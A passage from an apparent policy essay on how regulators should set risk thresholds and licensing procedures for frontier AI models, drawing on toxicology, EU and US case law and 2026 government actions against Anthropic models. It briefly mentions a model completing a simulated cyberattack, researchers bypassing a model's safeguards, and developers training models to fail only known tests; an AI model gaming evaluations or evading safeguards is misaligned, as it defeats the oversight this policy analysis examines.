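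Someone must also decide what test result is enough for concern. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack in at least one of ten attempts. A regulator could set the threshold at one complete attack, require five, or count any model that gets through 20 steps. Graders will also have to judge borderline results, such as instructions for growing a virus that omit a detail only an expert would notice was missing. Mougan and colleagues argue that regulators make more of these judgments than necessary because they lack agreed methods for comparing evaluations. But they think that even with better methods, the final choice between a more informative test and a cheaper one will require a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

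Setting the margin for error partly means deciding how many test attempts to pay for. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. To bring that chance below 1%, testers would have to run 44 attempts. Toxicologists face the same problem. Douglas explains that, for any given experiment, a scientist can reduce missed dangers only by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Reducing both takes a better or larger experiment, and in the 1990s a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million. More testing also doesn't account for abilities that users discover after release, so the regulator has to decide how far below the danger level a model must score.

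Marginal risk depends on a baseline, and choosing the baseline is partly a moral decision. If the regulator counts every model that criminals can get, including stolen or recklessly released ones, each irresponsible act makes the next model look safer. If it ignores those models, it may restrict a careful developer without protecting anyone. Including them still seems right for an order against a single model, because the order is meant to prevent harm, not express disapproval. But a standard for all developers should not treat the worst developers' conduct as normal.

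Whether a regulator suspends a model can depend on whose losses it counts. Suppose that if it suspends a safe model, American users lose 1 and foreign users lose 3, and that if it fails to suspend a dangerous one, Americans lose 19. A regulator that counts only Americans would suspend a model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeded 1/20, or 5%. If the regulator also counts what foreign users lose from the suspension, this threshold rises to 4/23, or about 17%. But it should then count foreign victims of attacks too, and if their losses came to 57, the threshold would return to 5%. Counting foreigners' losses from only one of the two errors distorts the answer. The same is true of future generations, whom both a catastrophe and a long ban on useful research could harm.

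### The Red Book and its critics

American regulators have long tried to keep value judgments out of the science by dividing the work into two stages. The best-known plan for this is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a US National Research Council committee, known as the Red Book. In the first stage, risk assessment, scientists identify a hazard, estimate how its effects vary with the dose, estimate how many people are exposed and at what level, and describe the resulting risk. In the second, risk management, officials consider that risk along with costs, law and politics, and choose what to do. The division was meant to stop officials from bending the science to fit a decision they had already made.

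The committee wanted a clear distinction between the two activities but did not recommend putting them in separate institutions. It also recognised that scientists doing a risk assessment have to make choices that evidence cannot settle, and it wanted agencies to write guidelines so that scientists would make those choices openly and consistently.

Dioxin shows how large the effect of such a choice can be. Toxicologists disagree about whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. The Dow study could not settle the question because it had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect an increase in cancer of one percentage point. Countries that assume there is a safe dose have allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries, such as the United States, that assume there isn't. In her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas concluded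 that risk assessment cannot be called value-free and that the regulatory process must change to allow for this.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner made a related criticism in *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003). She wrote that most decisions about public health and the environment consist of many smaller ones that "zigzag" between science and policy. For example, researchers may know how soot affects the lungs of laboratory rats but not what concentration would kill one person in a million. An official setting a limit must fill that gap with an assumption, then return to the science to see what follows from it.

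The National Research Council itself moved away from a strict sequence. In 1996 it recommended that scientists, officials and affected people discuss a risk together from the start, and in 2009 it advised agencies to identify their options before assessing the risk. The 2009 advice suits AI regulation. As the table of thresholds shows, a regulator choosing between vetted access and no restriction needs to know whether the probability of danger is above about 1%, while one choosing between suspension and vetted access needs to know whether it is above 80%. If testers know which choice the regulator faces, they can design their tests to inform it.

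Other parts of the Red Book's scheme fit AI less well. A toxicologist can give rats ten times the dose, but it is unclear what the dose of an AI model would be. More users, more computing time and more skilled users could each increase the harm, probably in different ways.

The Red Book's basic rule is still worth keeping. Even if testers cannot avoid value judgments, a minister who dislikes their results should not be able to change the number of successful attacks in the report.

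### Pfizer and the level of acceptable risk

In September 2002 an EU court upheld politicians' decision to ban an antibiotic in animal feed against the advice of their own scientists. Farmers had for years fed animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster, and many scientists feared that bacteria would become resistant and spread to people. In 1998 the EU's Council of ministers banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives, although nobody had proved the link. Its scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk from one of them, virginiamycin, and had not advised a ban. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, had sued to overturn the ban, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

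The judges in *Pfizer* held that scientists must assess the risk as thoroughly as the time allows, and public authorities must decide how much risk society should accept. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the judges would not let an authority act on "mere conjecture" and required expert advice that was excellent, independent and transparent. An authority may reject the advice only if it gives reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The expert committee's members had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, and the judges held that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

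*Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion case in the Court of First Instance about another of the banned antibiotics, describes the level of unacceptable risk as a "critical probability threshold" for harm, combined with the severity of the harm. This is close to the threshold in the formula above. The judges let authorities consider whether the harm would be severe, reversible or delayed, all of which affect L. They ruled out zero risk as a standard because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. They also upheld this second ban although the committee had given no opinion on the drug, since the Council already had evidence about similar antibiotics. An AI regulator might likewise rely on tests of a closely related model if it had to act before testers could examine the new one.

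The facts of the case don't fit neatly into the judges' division of labour. The committee had said that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passes from animals to people. When Denmark sent a new study of live rats, the committee replied that the study added nothing new. The Council thought it had enough evidence to act, partly because antibiotic resistance is almost irreversible. The two bodies may have disagreed less about what the rats showed than about how much proof to demand, which is the judgment Rudner described. By insisting on figures, the committee had in effect chosen a standard of evidence, perhaps without regarding that as a value judgment.

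The American executive order on frontier AI does not separate the task of measuring danger from the task of deciding how much danger is acceptable. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, and if the director also sets the threshold on the classified benchmark, the same official performs both tasks.

### Developers, agencies, legislatures and courts

In the European Union, developers make much of this decision themselves. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it must explain how it will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer normally defines tiers of capability, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template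 for such policies from the evaluation organisation METR, lists "risk acceptance determination" as a separate step after risk analysis.

One important limit on the developer's freedom is that the Code's signatories recognise they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But this mostly concerns how carefully a developer assesses and reduces risk, and does not determine how much remaining risk is too much. The Code is also voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may show compliance with the Act in another way. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to begin only on 2 August 2026.

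Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the best reasons for starting with developers. They assume that risks are changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators have little expertise or information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They therefore recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then adding more specific rules as regulators learn. But they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so their argument is a reason to let developers propose safety measures but a poor reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk.

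The formula shows how far the developer's incentives could diverge from society's. Suppose society would lose 10 units from restricting a safe model and 990 from failing to restrict a dangerous one, so its threshold is 1%. If the developer bears half of the first loss, as lost income, and only 5% of the second, its own threshold is 5 / (5 + 49.5), or about 9%. Even a completely honest developer, if it considered only its own losses, would release some models whose risk is several times society's threshold. Liability and fear for its reputation would narrow the gap, though probably not for a disaster larger than the company could pay for.

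Expert agencies don't have the same financial stake, and they can update a threshold much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They seem the right bodies to choose the tests, the number of attempts and the margin for error. But they can hide a value judgment inside a technical finding, much as Grimm suspected Canadian judges of doing. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing its threshold and its reasons before it tests a particular model, because it won't yet know which company the threshold will hurt.

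Legislatures have the best claim to decide which harms matter, whose losses count and roughly how cautious to be, because voters can remove legislators. A statute could describe the acceptable level of risk in words rather than as a probability, as trade law allows states to do, or it could rank the most important harms to prevent. But if the wording is too vague, the agency ends up making the choice, as happened with air-quality limits. Legislatures are also slow, so an agency may have to set a provisional risk level before they act.

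Courts are poorly placed to choose the level. In the antibiotics cases, the judges looked only for manifest errors, misuse of power and decisions clearly beyond the Council's discretion. They could still check that the Council had examined the evidence carefully and had reasons for rejecting its committee's advice. This kind of review can also help people who think a regulator has done too little. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) considers how far the precautionary principle can help them challenge the regulator's measures. An AI regulator that refused to restrict a model would need to explain its threshold as carefully as one that suspended it.

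### The superintelligence statement and public opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Requiring both would give scientists and the public a veto each. The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement had more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, when the Center for AI Safety described it in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

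The two conditions correspond roughly to the two tasks in *Pfizer*. Scientists judge whether developers can control the technology, and the public judges whether to accept the remaining risk. Requiring both is sensible, because the public might reject a safe technology or want an unsafe one. But the first condition also includes a value judgment, since scientists could agree that the chance of losing control is 1% and still disagree about whether that is "safe". The statement doesn't specify this threshold, which countries' citizens must agree, or how to measure their agreement. It also puts the whole burden on those who want to proceed, so the prohibition continues if scientists remain divided. This is a serious drawback for people who share Carlsmith's worry about what else could go wrong during a long pause.

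The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults in the same week (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In it, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at all, or at least until somebody proves it safe. Only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development, according to a commenter's summary in reply to *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). For a random sample of this size, the sampling error on the 64% figure is about two percentage points.

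The larger uncertainty is what the answers mean. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the poll, and few people asked about a powerful technology will say they want it before it is safe. The 64% figure also doesn't measure what level of risk people would accept. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in return for new medicines could give the same answer as someone who would accept no risk at all. The poll is good evidence that Americans want more caution than they were getting in 2025, but a regulator could not derive a threshold from it.

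A citizens' panel might come closer. The organisers choose members of the public at random, give them time to question experts, and ask them for a recommendation. Ireland used a panel of 99 citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion before the 2018 referendum. For AI, the organisers could ask about false alarms instead of probabilities, for example how many harmless models members would accept suspending for six months to stop one that would help criminals shut down hospitals. If the typical answer were nine, the threshold for suspending a model would be a 10% probability that it would give such help.

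Such a panel would have no binding authority, and whoever chose the experts could influence the outcome. A legislature could still learn something from its answers that it couldn't learn from test results or ordinary polls. The members might well give different answers for different harms, perhaps accepting two false alarms to prevent a wave of credit-card fraud and a thousand to prevent an engineered epidemic. The regulator would then need a separate threshold for each, about 33% for the fraud and 0.1% for the epidemic.

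## Licensing procedure: standards, burden of proof, reasons and review

Even if a legislature chooses a sensible threshold, officials may misapply it. They might test the wrong version of a model or treat one company more leniently than its rival. A fair procedure makes such mistakes less likely and easier to correct, but it takes time, and a dangerous model may do harm in the meantime.

### From application to appeal

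Suppose a developer wants a licence to release a model that is good at finding software flaws, and the law forbids releasing any model that would enable an untrained person to break into a hospital's network.

Before applying, the developer needs to know what it will have to show. Published criteria let it build the right safeguards while it is still training the model. They also stop officials from inventing a requirement after learning whose model they are judging. Mark and Scher explain that in the United States a court can strike down an agency's rules as "arbitrary and capricious", so the agency needs evidence for its criteria and has to apply them consistently.

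A developer could also complain that the regulator had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed such a claim by a woman whose village demanded a 33-foot easement before connecting her home to the water supply, when it asked other owners for 15 feet. Mark and Scher doubt that AI developers would often win on this ground, but they advise regulators to document the safety failures behind each refusal.

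The developer submits its test results, and the regulator's testers repeat the important tests on the version the developer plans to release, to guard against selective reporting. The regulator should also disclose its own evidence so that the developer can point out, for example, that the testers ran the model without its monitoring system.

A hearing lets the developer correct mistakes before they do damage. The person who decides on the license should not have run the tests or negotiated with the developer, because people are slow to find fault with their own work.

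If the regulator refuses the licence, its written reasons should connect the evidence to the threshold and explain why a milder condition, such as vetted access, would not be enough. Officials who must give these reasons will find it harder to refuse on grounds they cannot admit, such as the company's politics, and the next applicant can learn from the decision.

Without a time limit on licensing decisions, officials could block a model by never deciding, and the developer would have no refusal to appeal. If the developer gets the licence automatically when the limit passes, a dangerous model could be released because the regulator was short of staff, but if the application fails instead, officials have little reason to hurry. For severe risks, the best rule is probably to treat silence as a refusal that the developer can appeal at once.

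Appeals should go to a court or tribunal that is independent of the regulator and can order a new decision. Judges can check whether the regulator applied its published criteria and whether the evidence supports its reasons without repeating the tests themselves.

Licences should expire because users discover new abilities after a model's release. Refusals should also be reviewed, since a freely available model may soon have the same abilities. Mark and Scher add a legal reason for expiry, based on *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). A university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no explanation. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because his claim to the job had ended with the contract. By the same reasoning, an indefinite licence would give a developer an indefinite claim. But this reasoning would also let a government remove an unpopular developer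 by letting its licence lapse without explanation, so the statute should require reasons for refusing a renewal.

### Who has to prove the case

Under a licensing scheme, the developer has to justify its model before releasing it, whereas under a prohibition order the model is lawful until the regulator proves the case against it. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) defend licensing in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, arguing that regulators have relied too much on remedies that come after the harm. They would require developers of high-risk systems to show in advance that a system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction.

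Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 100 developers each submit a model. Tests show that 65 are safe and five are dangerous, but leave 30 in doubt. Three of those 30 are dangerous, though nobody knows which. All 30 stay off the market if developers bear the burden, and all 30 go on sale if the regulator does. Putting the burden on developers therefore holds back 27 safe models to stop three dangerous ones. By the formula for inductive risk, this is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as holding back a safe one. That is plausible for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but much less plausible for one that might help someone write spam.

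Developers have better access to the evidence, since they have the model, the training records and usually more money than the regulator. If the regulator had to prove danger, a developer could benefit from not looking for it. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to run tests, but it will prefer easy ones, so the regulator should choose the tests.

Nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, and a law that required such proof would amount to a ban. So the law has to set how much evidence is enough. For example, it might require the developer to show that skilled testers spent 500 hours trying to get past the model's safeguards and failed.

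Drug approval works because regulators and companies broadly agree on what counts as evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) examines whether the approach would suit frontier models. It defines approval regulation as requiring minimum experiments and granting a licence based at least partly on the results. The paper finds that this approach fits frontier models poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define, and many companies may be involved in developing and deploying it. Nobody can list all the harms or reliably estimate their probabilities. The harms may also spread to people who never used the product, which is less common with drugs.

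Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, and they expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests. Their doubts are most serious for the burden of proof, because without an accepted experiment, a developer cannot know what would satisfy the regulator. It would therefore make sense to begin with dangers that testers can already measure fairly well, such as hacking, and to add others as the tests improve.

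The law can also split the burden of proof. The developer would have to carry out the required tests and meet the published standard. If it did, the regulator could still refuse the licence, but only by proving that the tests had missed something. In the United States, the Constitution may require a similar split.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

A prior restraint stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, such as a court order against publishing an article, from an administrative one, such as a licensing scheme. Courts very rarely allow the classic kind. In 1979 a federal court did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar material, so the courts never decided whether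 the order was lawful.

Courts are more likely to accept a licensing scheme for speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. These safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The last safeguard conflicts with Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal to put the burden of proof on developers. If releasing a model counts as protected speech, Congress could require developers to supply evidence but probably could not make them bear the whole burden of proof.

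The conflict disappears if courts see the scheme as content-neutral, regulating what a model can do rather than the ideas it expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system for park events did not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still needed adequate standards and effective judicial review. Mark and Scher think an AI scheme could be either content-neutral or content-based. Testing whether a model seeks power looks neutral, but testing whether it will write bioweapon instructions depends on what the text says.

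A developer has some protection even if its model is not speech, because the government may not take away an existing licence without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three things to decide how much procedure is due: how much the licence matters to its holder, how far better procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government. Georgia used to suspend uninsured drivers' licences after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the state first had to give drivers a hearing on whether they might be liable. Mark and Scher infer that a regulator would normally have to give a developer a hearing before withdrawing its licence. In emergencies, however, courts have let officials seize diseased food and hold the hearing later, and Mark and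 Scher expect courts to treat an imminently dangerous model the same way.

In their view, no existing US agency could run such a scheme. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, but that law is mainly for securing supplies the country needs, not for keeping products off the market.

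If Congress did act, the agency would still have to write its criteria, which is slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant draft rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. That is longer than Chinese developers' average lag behind American ones, so a rule could be out of date before it took effect. To collect the same information from ten or more companies, the agency would also need a separate approval, which can take more than six months.

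Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these steps. The White House reviews seem easier to give up. Public comment is more valuable, since a hospital or a small software company may notice a problem that the agency and the large developers have missed. Congress could let the agency put urgent criteria into effect immediately, then take comments and revise the criteria by a fixed date.

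### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The June executive order includes some elements of licensing, such as a government assessment and up to 30 days of early access for officials, but not the duties that usually come with licensing. According to the Federal Register text, the order disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that disagrees with its designation therefore cannot use the order to demand a hearing, an explanation or a prompt decision.

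The order also leaves gaps. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it does not define a "covered frontier model", and that its voluntary design may fall short if large developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) adds that the order does not define "trusted partners" or limit how long their early access lasts, so in principle the government and a developer could agree never to release a model beyond those partners. The article is hostile to the administration, but these omissions are plain from the order's text.

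Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that cites Axios. But leading companies had yet to see the details on the day of the White House briefing in early August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. In September the standards were still unknown, and neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had happened, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

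The reviews can be quick. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A formal procedure with a hearing might well have taken longer than 12 days. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of a later model "productive". But outsiders do not know what officials tested or what would have led them to refuse clearance.

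The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats. Nothing in the public text of the order would prevent this.

The libertarian Cato Institute makes a similar complaint. It notes that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato concludes that companies cannot turn to the courts, because officials need not publish their reasons. That goes a little too far, since export controls at least produce an order that somebody can challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a lawsuit filed within 11 days of the June order. But a judge cannot easily tell whether officials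 followed criteria that nobody outside the government has seen.

The administration has since asked companies to submit to more checks. On 29 September the heads of six of them signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year, CNA (2026) reported. These audits of developers may produce useful evidence for a later licensing scheme, but they do not check the government's own decisions.

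### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Congress has not given any American agency this power. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

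Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to make the case for withdrawing one, though it can require the developer to supply much of the evidence. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand documents. Each demand must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed and the deadline, and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure such as withdrawal, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding.

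The Act borrows further protections from EU product safety law. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The standard for a withdrawal is vaguer than the procedure. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition, and the article otherwise requires only that a request be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the harshest measure therefore has the less demanding test, although the EU's general duty to act proportionately would partly compensate.

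The Commission sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this the first such warning linked to specific incidents. As of early October, no enforcement steps beyond demands for information had been reported.

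Much of the contact has been informal here too. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about security incidents before they told the public. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that a Commission official spoke of maintaining a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early. Dialogue can fix a problem faster than a formal case. However, the Trump administration has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies, and if a dialogue ends without a published decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer satisfied the Commission or the Commission backed down under pressure.

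### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published a proposal to control exports of 23 listed AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

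A company can see from the draft whether the rules would affect it and can argue for changes before the list becomes final. The exemption for public technology is also sensible, since controlling exports of something anyone can download would reduce the danger very little. A published list does not by itself make the later decisions fair, because officials could still grant or refuse individual licences without disclosing their reasons. Until the list is final, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported. This gives the government early information and burdens exporters much less than a ban would.

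### Requests without a formal decision

Governments sometimes restrict research just by asking. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research (cited in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The agency wanted any further work to go through small, tightly defined teams that coordinate with it (Head Topics, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

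On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies appeared to be continuing their work. The reports mention no formal decision, legal basis or end date for the request.

An informal request has advantages. Officials can make it within hours and adjust it as they learn more. The company can refuse, at least in theory, and limiting the work to a small team is much milder than banning it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the government about the weaknesses, so officials could build on a working relationship.

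But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse, especially after Michael's remark about cooperation. If it complies, there is no order to appeal, and researchers who lose access to the work may never learn why. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, and police officers then visited them. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Court treated the scheme as an unlawful prior restraint because the distributor had not really been free to ignore it.

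Courts will review few of the requests that officials make to AI companies, because a company that gladly complies is unlikely to sue. It would help if officials had to put every request in writing and state their reasons, the legal power they could use if the company refused, and the date the request expires. An independent inspector could read the secret requests.

### The case for speed and secrecy

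Ten working days for a hearing may be too long. The files of Meta's LLaMA model leaked within a week of its release. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, an order issued after the hearing will achieve almost nothing. The same is true if someone is stealing the weights, or if the model has already begun to break into other systems.

Publishing full reasons can also do harm. If a published decision identified the encryption method a model had broken, criminals would know which method to attack. Secrecy also protects the tests themselves, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail only those.

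These are good arguments for keeping some details secret, but not for hiding the whole standard. A regulator could announce that it tests whether a model can take over a hospital's network without expert help, and say what success rate is too high, while keeping the test network secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should only select models for closer evaluation. A secret trigger would then do less damage, because it would lead only to more testing.

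Hearings can also protect secrets. In Britain, a government law officer can appoint a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. This is worse than an open hearing, because the advocate can barely consult the client after reading the evidence. The restriction may matter less for AI, since some of the developer's engineers could get security clearance and explain what the test results mean.

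### Short interim orders followed by full reasons

A possible compromise is to let officials suspend a model immediately, with a brief written statement of the danger, if the order expires automatically after a short time. Before it expires, officials would run tests, hear from the developer and write full reasons for any longer restriction. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the order.

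An invented example shows why the time limit matters. There is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and ten days of testing will settle the question. Suspending a safe model costs its users 1 unit a day, and leaving a dangerous one online costs 19 units a day. If the model stays online during the tests, the expected loss is

0.1 × 19 × 10 = 19.

If officials suspend it for those ten days, the expected loss is

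0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9.

The suspension is clearly better, but the loss grows if the model proves safe and officials are slow to lift the order. Once the suspension of a safe model lasts more than about 21 days, the expected loss exceeds 19, and leaving the model online during testing would have been better.

In the United States, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it once for the same period if there is a good reason, and for longer only if the other side agrees. An AI statute could copy this by letting a regulator suspend a model for 14 days, with one extension if a judge approves it.

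Officials could abuse even a short order. They might issue a new one each time the last expired, or suspend a model for two weeks just before a rival's launch. The statute should forbid a second order based on the same evidence. It could also require the government to compensate the developer if officials had no reasonable grounds for the order, but not merely because the model turned out to be safe. In the example, where each suspended model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, nine in ten would be safe even though every suspension was justified. A regulator that had to pay compensation in all those cases might stop acting on risks of that size.

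A short order may also expire before a court can review it. American courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, with an exception for disputes that are too brief to litigate and likely to recur between the same parties. A developer might not qualify for the exception, and once the suspension ends it might prefer not to annoy the regulator by suing. Officials should therefore still have to publish their full reasons after an order expires, with secret details removed. Otherwise they could avoid explaining a suspension by lifting it the day before the reasons were due.

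## The June 2026 US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, four days longer than a temporary restraining order can last without an extension. The Commerce Department issued it without explaining its evidence. Most of what the public knows comes from leaked letters, social media posts, a congressional hearing and Anthropic's own account.

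### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

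Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

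Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.

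Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions Anthropic had agreed to: it would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

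Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The promises about future models go well beyond fixing one flaw in Fable 5. They may be good policy, but a developer can't easily refuse to make them while its best products are offline.

### Two accounts of the danger

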